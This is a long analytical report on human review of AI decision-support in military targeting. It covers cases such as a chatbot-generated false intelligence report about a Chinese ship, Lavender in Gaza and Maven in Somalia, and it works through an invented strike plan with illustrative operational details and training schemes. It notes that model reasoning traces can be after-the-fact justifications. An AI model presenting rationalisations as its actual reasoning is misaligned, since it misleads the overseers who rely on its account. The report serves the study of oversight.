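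Independent checks take time, and a second source may be wrong and lead the reviewer to reject a legitimate target. Armed forces put schools and clinics near bases and sometimes use civilian buildings, so a reviewer can't tell from a website alone what a building is used for. But a conflict between the website and the record would have given someone a reason to stop and ask about the building.

### The Chinese ship that wasn't carrying nuclear parts

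In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated through the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. One of their sources called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

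An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about reporting from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report, which officers are used to trusting, and sent it out. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official told CNN that the government's tools were mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

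The format mattered because it hid how the conclusion was reached. An officer who receives a standard report normally assumes that a trained analyst has weighed the sources. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer unchanged, some readers would probably have asked where it came from. Running the text through AI a second time gave it the right headings and tone but apparently didn't test whether the cargo was what the chatbot had claimed.

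Commanders responded to the report by preparing an interception, which four sources described to CNN. BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs* cites two sources who said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and that military aircraft were already in the air. Boarding a Chinese ship by force because of a false report could have led to fighting between two nuclear powers.

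Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the intelligence behind the report. They discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the interception. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and the special operations command in the Pacific didn't respond to CNN's requests for comment, and that US Central Command didn't immediately respond to AFP's. The public account therefore rests on anonymous sources, as the account of Minab largely does.

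This was a late success for human review. The officials checked the material the document was based on, which the reviewers at Minab apparently didn't do. They could do so because that material was still available, and because an interception takes time and can be cancelled while the aircraft are in the air. Nobody has explained publicly what prompted them to look, so it is unclear whether a standard check before any boarding worked as a safeguard or the United States was lucky that one officer happened to be suspicious.

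This one success also doesn't show that late checks usually work. The public heard about it because several people chose to talk to CNN, and an error that nobody caught would have left no such story. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the CNN report, cites one source who said such a tool had invented something for American intelligence staff on at least one other occasion. Several sources thought younger analysts, who are used to chatbots, were especially likely to trust them without asking enough questions. Some older officials blamed pressure to produce intelligence faster.

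Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may describe the analyst, though nobody has reported whether the analyst had any evidence against the chatbot's answer. It doesn't describe the officers further along the chain very well, because they seem to have trusted a colleague's report and probably didn't know that it contained a machine's output. Warning them about automation bias would have done little good unless the report had been labelled as AI-assisted.

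Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources. A commander could require every report to state which conclusions came from AI and to link each one to the original evidence. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government now use different tools under different rules, with no single standard for verifying their output.

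### Lavender and the rubber stamp

The best-known allegation of cursory human review concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that in the early days of the war, soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices of which suspected Hamas members to bomb. Keating notes that they did so despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. One intelligence source in +972's article described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

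The army rejected this account. It denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

These accounts conflict, but both could be partly true. An army can have a rule that requires an independent examination while its officers, with many names to get through, spend 20 seconds on each. Only records of how long officers spent, what they looked at and how many names they rejected would show what usually happened, and outsiders don't have those records.

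If +972's sources are right, the reviewer's approval adds almost nothing to the system's own reliability, although a human formally authorised every attack. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 people and 100 of them are not militants. A reviewer who approves every name leaves all 100 on the list. A reviewer who checks only whether each person is a man will remove any women selected by mistake, but will still approve every man the system wrongly marked.

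Unlike the reviewers at Minab, who appear to have believed their information was sound, the army, by +972's account, had an estimate of how often Lavender was wrong and went ahead anyway. Better training would do little to help, because an officer who knows that one name in ten may be wrong still can't tell in 20 seconds which one it is.

### What the Somalia study can and cannot show

A few dramatic cases can't show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous overall. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, tried to answer this broader question by studying American strikes in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published with The Intercept on 18 November, concludes that civilian harm increased after the US military introduced Maven there, and that there is no evidence the technology reduced it.

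According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, American forces began using Maven's image-recognition software in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase where US special forces were stationed. The study depends on this date, which only recently became public, because it lets researchers compare the periods before and after.

Such a comparison can test the claim that AI would make strikes safer. If Maven had greatly reduced civilian deaths, one would expect some sign of it in the later figures, but Shabibi reports none. This evidence is useful because the American public has mostly had to rely on the military's own claims about the benefits.

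The comparison can't show that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon still keeps secret which strikes used it, so researchers can't compare strikes with AI to strikes without it. In March 2017 President Trump also loosened the rules for attacks in parts of Somalia, and the military then carried out many more of them. If each strike is as dangerous to civilians as before, doubling the number of strikes will double civilian harm even if the software makes no difference. Measuring harm per strike would account for the number of strikes, but not for a change in the kind of target or in how much risk to civilians commanders accept. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan, which suggests that looser control may account for part of the harm.

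The figures also don't show what the human reviewers did. They might have accepted false detections, or they might have correctly rejected many and been misled by other intelligence. To find out which happened, researchers would need the Pentagon to release a list of the strikes that used Maven, with what the software detected and what people decided.

Shabibi describes one attack in enough detail to show what part people played. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. According to Barakat, a survivor, it was carrying him and two friends home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected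 a vehicle, but the commander couldn't tell from that alone who was inside.

### What was missing in each case

Human review failed at Minab because the reviewers lacked information about the target. They came from professions that know how to validate targets, but an analyst's note from years earlier, saying that the site had changed, never reached the database they used. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to consult another source. The civilian-harm team's work might have provided one, but the team lacked the authority to insist on being involved.

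The officers who received the report on the Chinese ship also lacked information, because they didn't know that a chatbot had identified the cargo. The analyst probably lacked knowledge, either of the material or of how confident a chatbot can sound when it is wrong. Officials had barely enough time and authority, but they used them to stop the boarding.

Accounts of how officers reviewed Lavender's output conflict. By +972's account, the officers mainly lacked time, and more time would have helped only if they also had evidence from outside the system. By the army's account, its rules already provided for a proper examination.

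The Somalia figures don't show why human review failed, because nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven or what information the reviewers had. In the attack on Barakat's vehicle, if his account is right, the commander lacked information about who was inside. He was in the middle of a raid and may have had no time to find out.

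## What must a reviewer know and be able to do?

A reviewer needs experience planning the kind of operation under review, an understanding of what the software does well and badly, the ability to trace a claim to its source and date, and a working knowledge of targeting law. They also need to know their own biases and have the standing to refuse a plan. Nobody has tested this list as a whole, but following one review from start to finish helps explain why each item is on it.

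### Four faults in an invented plan

The plan that follows is invented, figures included. On Wednesday a task force commander orders the staff to keep enemy ammunition trucks off a coast road until 06:00 on Friday. An officer passes the order to a planning agent, which returns this draft:

- Four strike aircraft take off at 02:00 on Thursday and reach the target area, 600 kilometres away, at 02:40.
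- They wait there for 20 minutes while another aircraft jams the enemy's air-defence radars.
- At 03:00, two of them destroy the road's only viaduct and two destroy an ammunition warehouse nearby. All four carry bombs with infrared seekers, which steer by the target's heat.
- Each aircraft needs 9.5 tonnes of fuel and takes off with 7.5. A tanker supplies the missing 2 tonnes.
- The target database lists the warehouse as a military site. Expected civilian casualties: none.

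The reviewer starts with the fuel. Each aircraft burns 1 tonne in take-off and climb, 3 tonnes on the way out, 1.5 while waiting and 3 on the way home, and should land with 1 tonne in reserve. That makes 9.5 tonnes, as stated, so each aircraft is 2 tonnes short. But four aircraft need fuel, not one:

$$4 \times (9.5 - 7.5) = 8 \text{ tonnes}$$

The tanker can supply only 2 tonnes of fuel. That would be enough without the 20-minute wait, because each aircraft would then need 8 tonnes and 4 × (8 − 7.5) = 2. The agent seems to have calculated the fuel before it added the jamming and not updated the figure. An inexperienced reviewer might fix the shortfall by cutting the wait. Someone who has planned such missions knows that the aircraft would then fly into working air defences, and asks for more tanker fuel instead.

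The forecast, in a separate weather report, is for unbroken cloud down to 500 metres. An infrared seeker can't pick out a building through thick cloud, so the bombs would have a clear view for only about the last two seconds of their fall. A bomb that steers to fixed coordinates by satellite signal would solve this problem, but switching to it makes an out-of-date target record more dangerous, because the bomb hits whatever stands at the coordinates and the cloud will keep any pilot from seeing the building first.

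The warehouse record is out of date. The reviewer opens the database entry and finds that it was last updated in 2017. A satellite image from last month shows civilian lorries at the gate, and the officer who deals with relief agencies says one agency has stored flour there since 2021.

That leaves the viaduct. Destroying it would keep ammunition trucks off the road until Friday morning, as ordered, but it would also block all other traffic. The commander chose 06:00 because a friendly brigade will drive up the same road then. This is in the brigade's order, but nobody entered it into the agent. Bombing a stretch of ordinary road would have been better, because engineers could repair it in a few hours.

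### What the five doctrinal tests find

American staffs judge any course of action (COA) by whether it is suitable, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete. New software hasn't replaced that doctrine. The U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026), a guide for writers of theatre strategies and campaign plans, still treats joint and service doctrine as the authoritative source for planning.

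The invented plan is suitable (joint doctrine usually says "adequate") if judged only by the one-line order, because no truck can cross once the viaduct is gone. But it is unsuitable given the reason for the order, and a reviewer can see that only if they know about Friday's advance.

A reviewer applying the feasibility test, which covers time, space and resources, would catch the tanker figure at once. The infrared bombs fail the test too, but a reviewer could easily miss that because the aircraft are in range and the bombs are in stock. The reviewer needs some knowledge of the bomb to realise that clear air is one of the resources it requires.

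Under American joint doctrine, an acceptable course of action must be worth the losses it risks and consistent with the law of war. As written, the plan risks four aircraft to close an important road and harms no civilians, so it appears acceptable. A reviewer who knew about the flour or the brigade would reject it.

A distinguishable plan differs substantially from the other candidates. Suppose the agent offered two alternatives, the same attack an hour later and the same attack from the north. Both fail the test, and the reviewer should ask for a real alternative. Applying the test would not reveal any of the four faults, since all three drafts share them. But a draft that attacked the trucks and left the viaduct standing might have led someone to ask which the commander preferred.

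The plan passes the completeness test because it states the forces, support, timing and intended result. The test is useful for finding omissions, but this plan omits nothing the doctrine requires.

| Fault | Test that can expose it | What the reviewer needs besides the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker fuel for four aircraft is 2 tonnes, not 8 | Feasible | Fuel use for each stage of the flight |
| Infrared bombs in cloud | Feasible | The forecast, and how the bomb finds its target |
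| Viaduct that a friendly brigade needs | Suitable, perhaps acceptable | The reason for the order |
| Warehouse record from 2017 | None | A recent source outside the database |

None of the five tests exposes the old record, because they all take the facts in the plan as given. They compare the draft with the order, the available forces and the other candidates, so it would deserve the same marks if the building really held ammunition. Staffs are supposed to catch such errors in target validation, but that check also fails if everyone relies on the same record, as reviewers apparently did at Minab. A headquarters could easily improve the completeness test by requiring a source and a date for every target. With that requirement, anyone could have seen that the draft was incomplete.

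### Knowing the operation

Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that Major General Claude called the errors in the Air Force's DASH-2 trial subtle rather than blatant. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* adds that some of the software's courses of action left out factors they should have covered. A reviewer has to know which factors matter to notice such omissions, and this knowledge comes mostly from having planned similar operations. The experience needs to be in the right field, since an artillery officer with twenty years' service might miss the problems with both the tanker and the seeker.

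Planning experience also includes knowing exactly what military words mean. Wong, a lieutenant colonel in the US Marine Corps Reserve who plans wargames in civilian life, illustrates this in *Alexa, Write my OPORD*, a short story about a future war (an OPORD is an operation order). The planning model in the story keeps confusing "delay", "disrupt" and "destroy", which are distinct tasks with different effects on an enemy unit. Its first three courses of action either exceed the headquarters' authority or carry the war into the enemy's mainland. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how often real models do this. But a civilian reader could take "disrupt" and "destroy" for a matter of style and miss the problem in the story's plan, which is the difference between disrupting traffic and destroying a viaduct.

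### Knowing the software

A reviewer should know what the developers built the system to do and what it does badly, both of which vary from tool to tool. Wilcox and Metcalf report that in experiments with staff officers from US Army North, language models lacked reliable calculation, real geographical reasoning, and dependable memory beyond the text they could process at once. However, Colonel Ohlund says in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *human machine teaming in battle management a collaborative effort across borders* that the DASH-3 tools could take account of fuel, time limits and routes. A reviewer who had learned from the Army experiments that AI can't handle fuel calculations would waste time rechecking tools like those in DASH-3, while one who had learned from DASH-3 that it can would have trusted the tanker figure.

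Reviewers also benefit from knowing how the software scores a COA. COA-GPT, the Army's experimental planner, simulates each COA and scores the result. Gallitelli describes the main score as 10 points for eliminating an enemy force or taking key terrain, and minus 10 for losing a friendly unit or having it retreat. The system also counts losses on both sides. Suppose it scored two versions of the coast road plan. Destroying the viaduct traps three convoys, which the aircraft then destroy, for 30 points. Bombing the road surface catches only one, for 10. The viaduct version wins by 20 points even though it strands the commander's own brigade, because the score doesn't include who can use the road on Friday. A reviewer who knows this will closely examine any COA that ranks first because it destroys a lot.

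In the version that Gallitelli examined, COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start of the simulation and couldn't change it afterwards. It lost more friendly units than programs that updated their orders during the fight. A reviewer of such a plan should ask what happens if the enemy moves.

### Tracing a claim to its source

In *From aye, aye to AI*, Harvey, a retired Australian air marshal, compares language models with written doctrine. Anyone can find out who wrote a piece of doctrine, who approved it and when it was last revised, but nobody can tell which training sources shaped a particular recommendation from a model. Harvey adds that the step-by-step reasoning some models print is better understood as a justification after the event than as a faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

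Asking the model why it chose the warehouse is therefore a poor way to check the choice. The reviewer has to check the documents the model drew on. In the invented plan, this means finding the single entry in "the target database" that the choice relied on, which was written by one office and last updated in 2017, rather than accepting the whole database as the source.

A reference in the draft isn't enough either, unless somebody opens it. Gallitelli cites a 2024 test in which Andrea Capaccioni asked two chatbots for bibliographies. ChatGPT 3.5 got two of ten references right, and Google's Bard got four. Both chatbots are obsolete and newer models do much better, but a false reference still looks just like a true one.

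Better displays would help. Gallitelli recommends a scheme from the Army Research Laboratory with three levels of information: the software's planned action, the reasons and constraints behind it, and the predicted outcome with its uncertainty. At the second level, the warehouse line would read "military site, by an entry of 2017", and even a tired reviewer might question the date. But the reviewer would still need other sources to check it against. In Wong's story, the intelligence officer corrects a model's damage estimate, which was based partly on fake news and social media posts, by comparing it with satellite images and reports from human sources.

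### Knowing enough law

According to Gallitelli, the law of targeting rests on distinction, military necessity, proportionality and humanity. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

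A warehouse that stores ammunition easily qualifies as a military objective, while one that stores a relief agency's flour does not. The answer would be much harder if the enemy also fed soldiers from that flour. The viaduct carries both military and civilian traffic, so destroying it might be lawful and still cut a town off from its hospital. Headquarters have lawyers to help settle such questions, but a reviewer must know enough to recognize them and give the lawyers the facts they need. A lawyer told only that the target is an "ammunition warehouse" will assess it as one, even if it actually stores flour.

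### Bias and the standing to refuse

The invented plan could lead reviewers into either automation bias or algorithm aversion. A reviewer who finds the fuel mistake may feel that the job is done and approve the corrected draft with three faults still in it. Another may conclude that the software is useless and discard the whole plan, including its sound jamming arrangements.

First drafts also anchor people's thinking. Wilcox and Metcalf think this is why the team in their July 2025 wargame stuck to the software's flawed plan, and they advise planners to think about a problem before they put it to a machine. Gallitelli points to an earlier bias, in how people word their requests. The staff officer in the example, who left Friday's advance out of the prompt, would be a bad choice as reviewer, because someone who didn't think of the brigade when writing the prompt probably won't think of it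 when reading the answer.

Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to act on a doubt, which the organisation has to provide. Suppose the reviewer is a captain who learns about the flour at 23:00, three hours before take-off. If the captain can only write a comment, the colonel who wants the plan finished may never read it. Gallitelli wants doctrine to spell out the commander's responsibility to validate, question or reject what the software produces, and to provide a procedure for when human and machine assessments conflict. Wilcox and Metcalf would have staff stop using the software whenever it begins to erode their understanding of the plan, and work without it until they understand the plan again. A headquarters could go further and let a reviewer suspend any target, so that only the approver could restore it, by signing a written explanation. This would sometimes delay good strikes,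 but at present nobody has to explain why they ignored a doubt.

### Military expertise or knowledge of AI?

Most officers who have written about this put military expertise first. Guthrie, on the Australian Army's website The Cove, argues that skill at writing prompts is no substitute for strategic thinking. He fears that staff will turn into "validators rather than thinkers", and wants them to challenge the software's output by testing its assumptions, looking for evidence against it and noticing where it has obscured an uncertainty. Harvey sees the effort of working out a decision from doctrine as part of what makes an officer competent. If the software does that work, a person may approve a decision without having had to understand it.

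Guthrie and Harvey argue from experience, and neither reports an experiment. Wilcox and Metcalf report observations, which they call anecdotal. The facilitator who noticed that their students had forgotten Taiwan had seen other students do the same since it dropped out of the news. Knowledge of AI would not have led the facilitator to make that remark. The mammogram study described earlier supports the same conclusion.

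However, Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that AI led novice planners to apply doctrine more deeply in a wargame at the US Army's Command and General Staff College in November 2025. If so, software can supply some of what experience used to. That would help with drafting, but it is less relevant to review, because a novice who writes a better plan with the software's help may still be unable to tell when the help is wrong.

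Those who stress technical knowledge don't claim that it can replace military judgement. Gallitelli writes that future commanders "do not need to be programmers", but wants officers to learn how AI systems work as well as how to operate them. Even Guthrie wants staff to understand the software's capacity and limits so that they can recognise anomalies. The two sides disagree mostly about how to spend limited time.

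A little arithmetic shows why the two kinds of knowledge are hard to rank. To catch a fault, a reviewer must first look closely at the line that contains it and then recognise that it is wrong, so the chance of success is

$$P = a \times r$$

where $a$ is the chance of examining the line and $r$ the chance of recognising the fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan makes 100 claims, one of them seriously wrong, and that the reviewer has an hour and needs five minutes to trace each claim. That allows 12. An experienced planner who knows nothing about the tool picks 12 at random and would recognise the fault nine times in ten, so $P$ is 0.12 × 0.9, or about 11 percent. A technician who knows how the tool fails can narrow the search to 20 doubtful claims, but recognises the fault only one time in five, which gives 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percent. Someone with both kinds of knowledge would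 catch it 54 percent of the time.

Real planners don't pick at random. They know from experience that strike plans often go wrong over refuelling, so they look there first. This raises their $a$ and is a fair reason to prefer the planner if a headquarters can have only one of the two.

In the medical trials, warnings about particular answers helped even doctors who had already taken a general course on AI. This suggests that "knowledge of AI" covers two things: a general understanding of AI and knowledge of a particular tool's errors. A reviewer probably gains more from learning that this tool doesn't recalculate fuel after a change than from a lecture on neural networks.

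### One reviewer or a team

Harvey shows that one person can have both kinds of knowledge. He has a doctorate in computer science, managed Australia's F-35 fighter project and directed its centre for the study of air power. Few armed forces can find many people like that. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, writes that people proficient in AI are scarce across the US military and that the Pentagon has not yet developed the mix of skills that AI-assisted wargaming requires. Reviewers of plans need much the same skills as the wargaming staff ARI describes.

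Most writers therefore propose a team. Gallitelli would combine the commander and staff with data analysts and specialists in working with AI, and would train planners and analysts in each other's work. In Wong's story, a corporal operates the model while specialists in intelligence, logistics, communications and firepower correct its drafts, and the developers help by video link from Hawaii. Wong recommends that tactical units have their own technical experts, that every planning group appoint one person to operate the software, and that the staff's information management officer become its authority on such tools. The video link may be the weak point, because communications fail in war. In the story, the model loses track of several missile batteries, possibly because of jamming.

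A team of specialists can miss a problem that falls outside everyone's field. In the coast road plan, specialists cover the fuel, the bombs and the legal question, but nobody is responsible for the viaduct. Wilcox and Metcalf say that good staff officers "own" a problem, as if its outcome affected them personally, and that a person will have to brief the plan and answer for it. This favours one named reviewer who has experience of the operation and knows the tool's usual failures. That reviewer can call on the specialists but remains responsible for the whole draft.

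A small unit may have only a lieutenant to review its plans. Harvey's proposal would help there, by using fixed rules outside the language model to limit what it may assert, make it defer to authoritative data and mark where a person must decide. One such rule could reject any target whose record nobody had checked in the past year. That rule would have stopped the attack on the flour store without any expertise from the lieutenant, but it couldn't have saved the viaduct unless someone had told the system why the commander wanted the road.

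## How are reviewers trained and tested?

Most of the AI training that American and British forces publicly describe teaches people to use the software or to build things with it. Little of it tests whether they can find mistakes in the software's output. This gap matters more as the tools spread. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by September 2026 it had more than 100,000.

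### Five recommendations from Georgetown

In the CSET report *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) gave commanders five recommendations for using decision-support systems safely, all concerning people and organisations. They assume that the software will continue to have flaws and that people are the last line of defence against them.

One proposal is for commanders to decide when, where and for what purpose staff may use a system, and to withdraw permission when conditions change. This guards against using a tool in a situation unlike the one its developers trained it for. The proposal is based on how the US Navy uses its Close-in Weapon System, a ship's gun that can fire by itself. Crews turn on automatic firing only under strict conditions and by a fixed procedure. A commander might likewise let an agent plan supply convoys but not draft target lists,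 and stop using it if the enemy began to jam its data feeds.

CSET also proposes that operators earn a qualification. Training would begin with study and experiments where mistakes do no harm, then combine classroom work with practical experience. People involved in lethal decisions would take a demanding exam tailored to their role, and their unit commander would award the qualification. This is meant to exclude people who can operate the system but don't know how it can mislead them. Research cited in the report found, for example, that people can become more likely to accept a wrong recommendation when a language model invents a justification for it. In the report's summary, CSET says operators "should" take the exams, but in the body it says only that systems "could" be paired with them, so it is a little unclear how firmly it recommends them.

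The exam has two weak points. It applies only to operators, so a lawyer or colonel who reads the finished plan but never uses the software could approve strikes without taking it. The commander who awards the qualification also has to fill shifts, which is a reason to pass weak candidates. An examiner from outside the unit would have less reason to do so.

Probasco and colleagues would also certify units, frequently if not continuously, because individual qualifications don't show that a whole headquarters can work with the software. Units would log how they use the system and share the results with data scientists and test experts. These checks are meant to identify units that were competent last year but have since changed staff or software, or now face a different enemy. Frequent certification is more urgent because Hegseth wants to field new models within 30 days of release. If a headquarters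 changed models every two months, a unit certified in January would be using its sixth model by December.

The last two recommendations are to give each unit a responsible AI officer and to collect incident reports centrally. The officer, like the safety officer many units already have, would advise users, pass on new guidance and report incidents. Operators and researchers could search the reports, so that one headquarters could learn from another's error. The analyst who noticed in 2019 that the Minab site had changed recorded it in a system that target planners didn't use. An officer whose job was to pass on such doubts might have told the planners, but only if the analyst had thought of it as a problem for AI, which was unlikely in 2019.

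Probasco and colleagues favour publishing at least some incident reports, partly so that a foreign government could recognise an AI failure instead of mistaking it for aggression. When they wrote, the Pentagon was still working out its process for recording AI incidents.

These proposals are sensible but rest mostly on analogies with ships' guns and safety officers. No experiment has compared a headquarters that follows them with one that doesn't.

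### What American forces teach

The broadest American offer is free training on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's site for commercial AI models. The Department of Defense says the training is meant to build confidence in using AI. Hegseth told everyone in the department to start using the tools immediately, in a letter quoted in the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The article lists planning among the uses of the site's version of ChatGPT. The Pentagon's AI office reported that by June more than 1.6 million personnel had used the site and created hundreds of thousands of AI agents (CDAO, 2026).

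Reviewers need to know when to distrust the software, so building confidence in it is a doubtful aim for their training, though a reasonable one for people who are afraid of it.

The Marine Corps has gone further and made a course compulsory. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026), an order of 8 May, requires every active and reserve Marine to complete it once by 31 December. The course is online and takes about 45 minutes. Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026) describes interviews with experts on policy and on uses of AI in operations. According to the order, the course emphasises "awareness rather than technical expertise". The order mentions no exam and no consequence for a Marine who learns nothing. Its stated goal is that Marines will want to keep experimenting with AI to work faster,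 while considering the risks.

Nobody should expect 45 minutes of training to produce a reviewer, and the Marine Corps, which plans intermediate and advanced courses for the 2027 fiscal year, doesn't claim that it will. The Corps requires more when it wants proof of a practical skill. Its *Approved Training Requirements for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* describes a trial basic drone operator course that Marines can start only if they hold a preliminary qualification and have completed 20 hours on a simulator. The comparison isn't exact, because flying takes practice that reading doesn't. But while an unskilled drone pilot usually crashes and finds out at once, an unskilled reviewer may approve bad plans for months without realizing it.

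*Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) describes a standard eight-hour, hands-on course on Maven itself, which the Army was still developing in March. The official in charge of the training plan said units were receiving Maven so fast that soldiers needed training on it as soon as possible. The first instructors finished their own week of training on 27 February, the day before the missiles hit the school in Minab, so any training Central Command's staff had by then was not this course. The article doesn't mention an exam or a rule that bars people who fail from using the system.

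The Command and General Staff College, where the Army educates its majors, will also add Maven to its main curriculum. This may prepare officers to review plans better than the eight-hour course does, because they will be studying planning at the same time and could learn to compare the software's drafts with their own.

One document gives more detail, but its origin is unconfirmed. The *Maven Smart System (MSS) Training Program* (2026) bears the name of US Army Europe and Africa (USAREUR-AF), but it is marked as an unofficial draft and appears on a non-government website. It sets out 25 courses. The first, for all personnel, lasts eight hours and ends with six practical tasks that each student must pass without help. Students spend most of the day logging in, filtering tables and making charts, and half an hour learning how to query the AI and what its output can't do.

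In the same draft, people who build AI tools get far more instruction about errors. Their 40-hour course opens with a required two-hour safety seminar and includes practice in detecting invented answers and attacking a system to find its weak points. Lieutenant colonels, more senior officers and the top enlisted ranks take a one-day course instead of the basic one. If the draft reflects real plans, engineers will learn more about the software's mistakes than the officers who read its output.

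Other Army courses have the same emphasis. The U.S. Army's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (2026) describes a five-day course in May that prepared instructors to teach soldiers to build their own data tools in Maven. At the staff college, 130 students took a new 48-hour elective on how language models work and how to build agents with them, according to EIN Presswire's *Beyond the basic rifleman*. Nearly two thirds of the students had little or no experience of using AI in operations. The elective's instructors compare AI to a rifle, which soldiers learn to take apart so that they know what to do when it malfunctions. The comparison doesn't fit review, because a soldier can tell when a rifle has jammed, whereas a faulty plan can look sound.

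In the nine-country aircraft experiment described earlier, people with a moderate background in AI followed its advice more often than people with none. This was only a correlation, and knowing how models work may well help a reviewer. But the result is a reason to test whether graduates reject wrong advice before assuming that training has made them more careful.

| Scheme | Who takes it | Length | What it tests | If a person fails |
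|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine basic AI course | Every Marine | About 45 minutes, once | No exam mentioned | Nothing mentioned |
| Army Maven operator course | Soldiers who will operate Maven | 8 hours | No exam mentioned | Nothing mentioned |
| Draft Maven user course, origin unconfirmed | All personnel of US Army Europe and Africa | 8 hours | Six practical tasks | No entry to later courses |
| Staff college elective | Volunteers | 48 hours | Students build agents | Course is optional |
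| Army AI officer specialty | Officers whom the Army selects | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| British AI ethics training | Varies by organisation | Not given | Not given | Not given |

No row includes a test of whether a person can spot a bad plan. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has rules on training, which a later section covers, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive leaves out decision-support systems.

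American policy on repeated training is also moving away from CSET's idea of constant certification. The Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025) told officials to relax how often staff must repeat cybersecurity training and removed a privacy course from the common list. There is a good case for cutting general office courses like these, since people learn little from clicking through the same slides every year, and a yearly AI course of that kind would be no better. Certification would be worth the time only if it made people review plans and measured how well they did it.

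The nearest American precedent for certifying users may be a course at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery. The NGA created the course for everyone who develops or uses its AI and held pilot classes in 2024. Developers and users get different material, suited to the problems they face, and the agency asks everyone who takes the certification to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. Probasco and colleagues call the programme an early leader. A pledge may make people take the subject seriously, but signing one does not show that an analyst would notice an outdated image.

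CSET's advice has shifted a little too. In 2025, Probasco and colleagues wanted training to start in safe settings. A year later, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommended putting new decision-support tools into command centres during real operations, partly to produce experienced users sooner. The two recommendations are compatible, because a person can train first and then learn more on the job, but people who learn to review during a war make their early mistakes when the targets are real.

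### AI officers in the US and Britain

The US Army created a career specialty for AI officers, 49B, on 31 October 2025. DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025) reports that serving officers could apply from 5 January to 6 February 2026, and that those selected would transfer by 1 October. The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) says they will receive graduate-level training and hands-on experience in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems. Neither article mentions an exam or says how long the training lasts or how many officers the Army wants.

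These officers could become very useful to reviewers, because someone who maintains a planning agent will know, for example, if it fails to recalculate fuel after a change. But their main job is to bring AI into more of the Army's work, which isn't the job CSET had in mind for the responsible AI officer. An officer whose career depends on getting a system into service may not be the best person to record its failures.

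Britain has come closer to CSET's proposal. The Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in 2024, and each of its organisations then named a senior officer for responsible AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 of these organisations, from the Royal Navy to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. Each officer submits a yearly statement on how their organisation governs AI, backed by evidence that auditors can check. The officers don't test or certify AI systems or direct how units use them.

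For day-to-day work, the ministry recommends more junior responsible AI officers who can refer problems to the senior one. It reports that early examples are "a model for success" but doesn't describe them. Its explanation repeats CSET's wording almost exactly and cites CSET's report, so it isn't independent evidence that the arrangement works.

The ministry acknowledges that its main difficulty is a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people, which every organisation raised in its statement. Over half the organisations have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and one of the ministry's central aids is a pack of playing cards that prompts development teams to discuss ethical questions. The report gives no course length or pass mark, and it does not make clear whether a British officer must pass anything before checking an AI-generated plan.

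NATO now uses Maven too. According to the defence publisher Janes (2026), its version became fully operational on 22 June 2026 and received security accreditation for classified networks. That accreditation covers the software and its networks, not the competence of the people who use them.

### What governments promised in 2023

In 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which lists measures that endorsing states agree they should take. One is to train personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what it can and can't do. The training should enable them to make judgements that fit the situation and should reduce the risk of automation bias.

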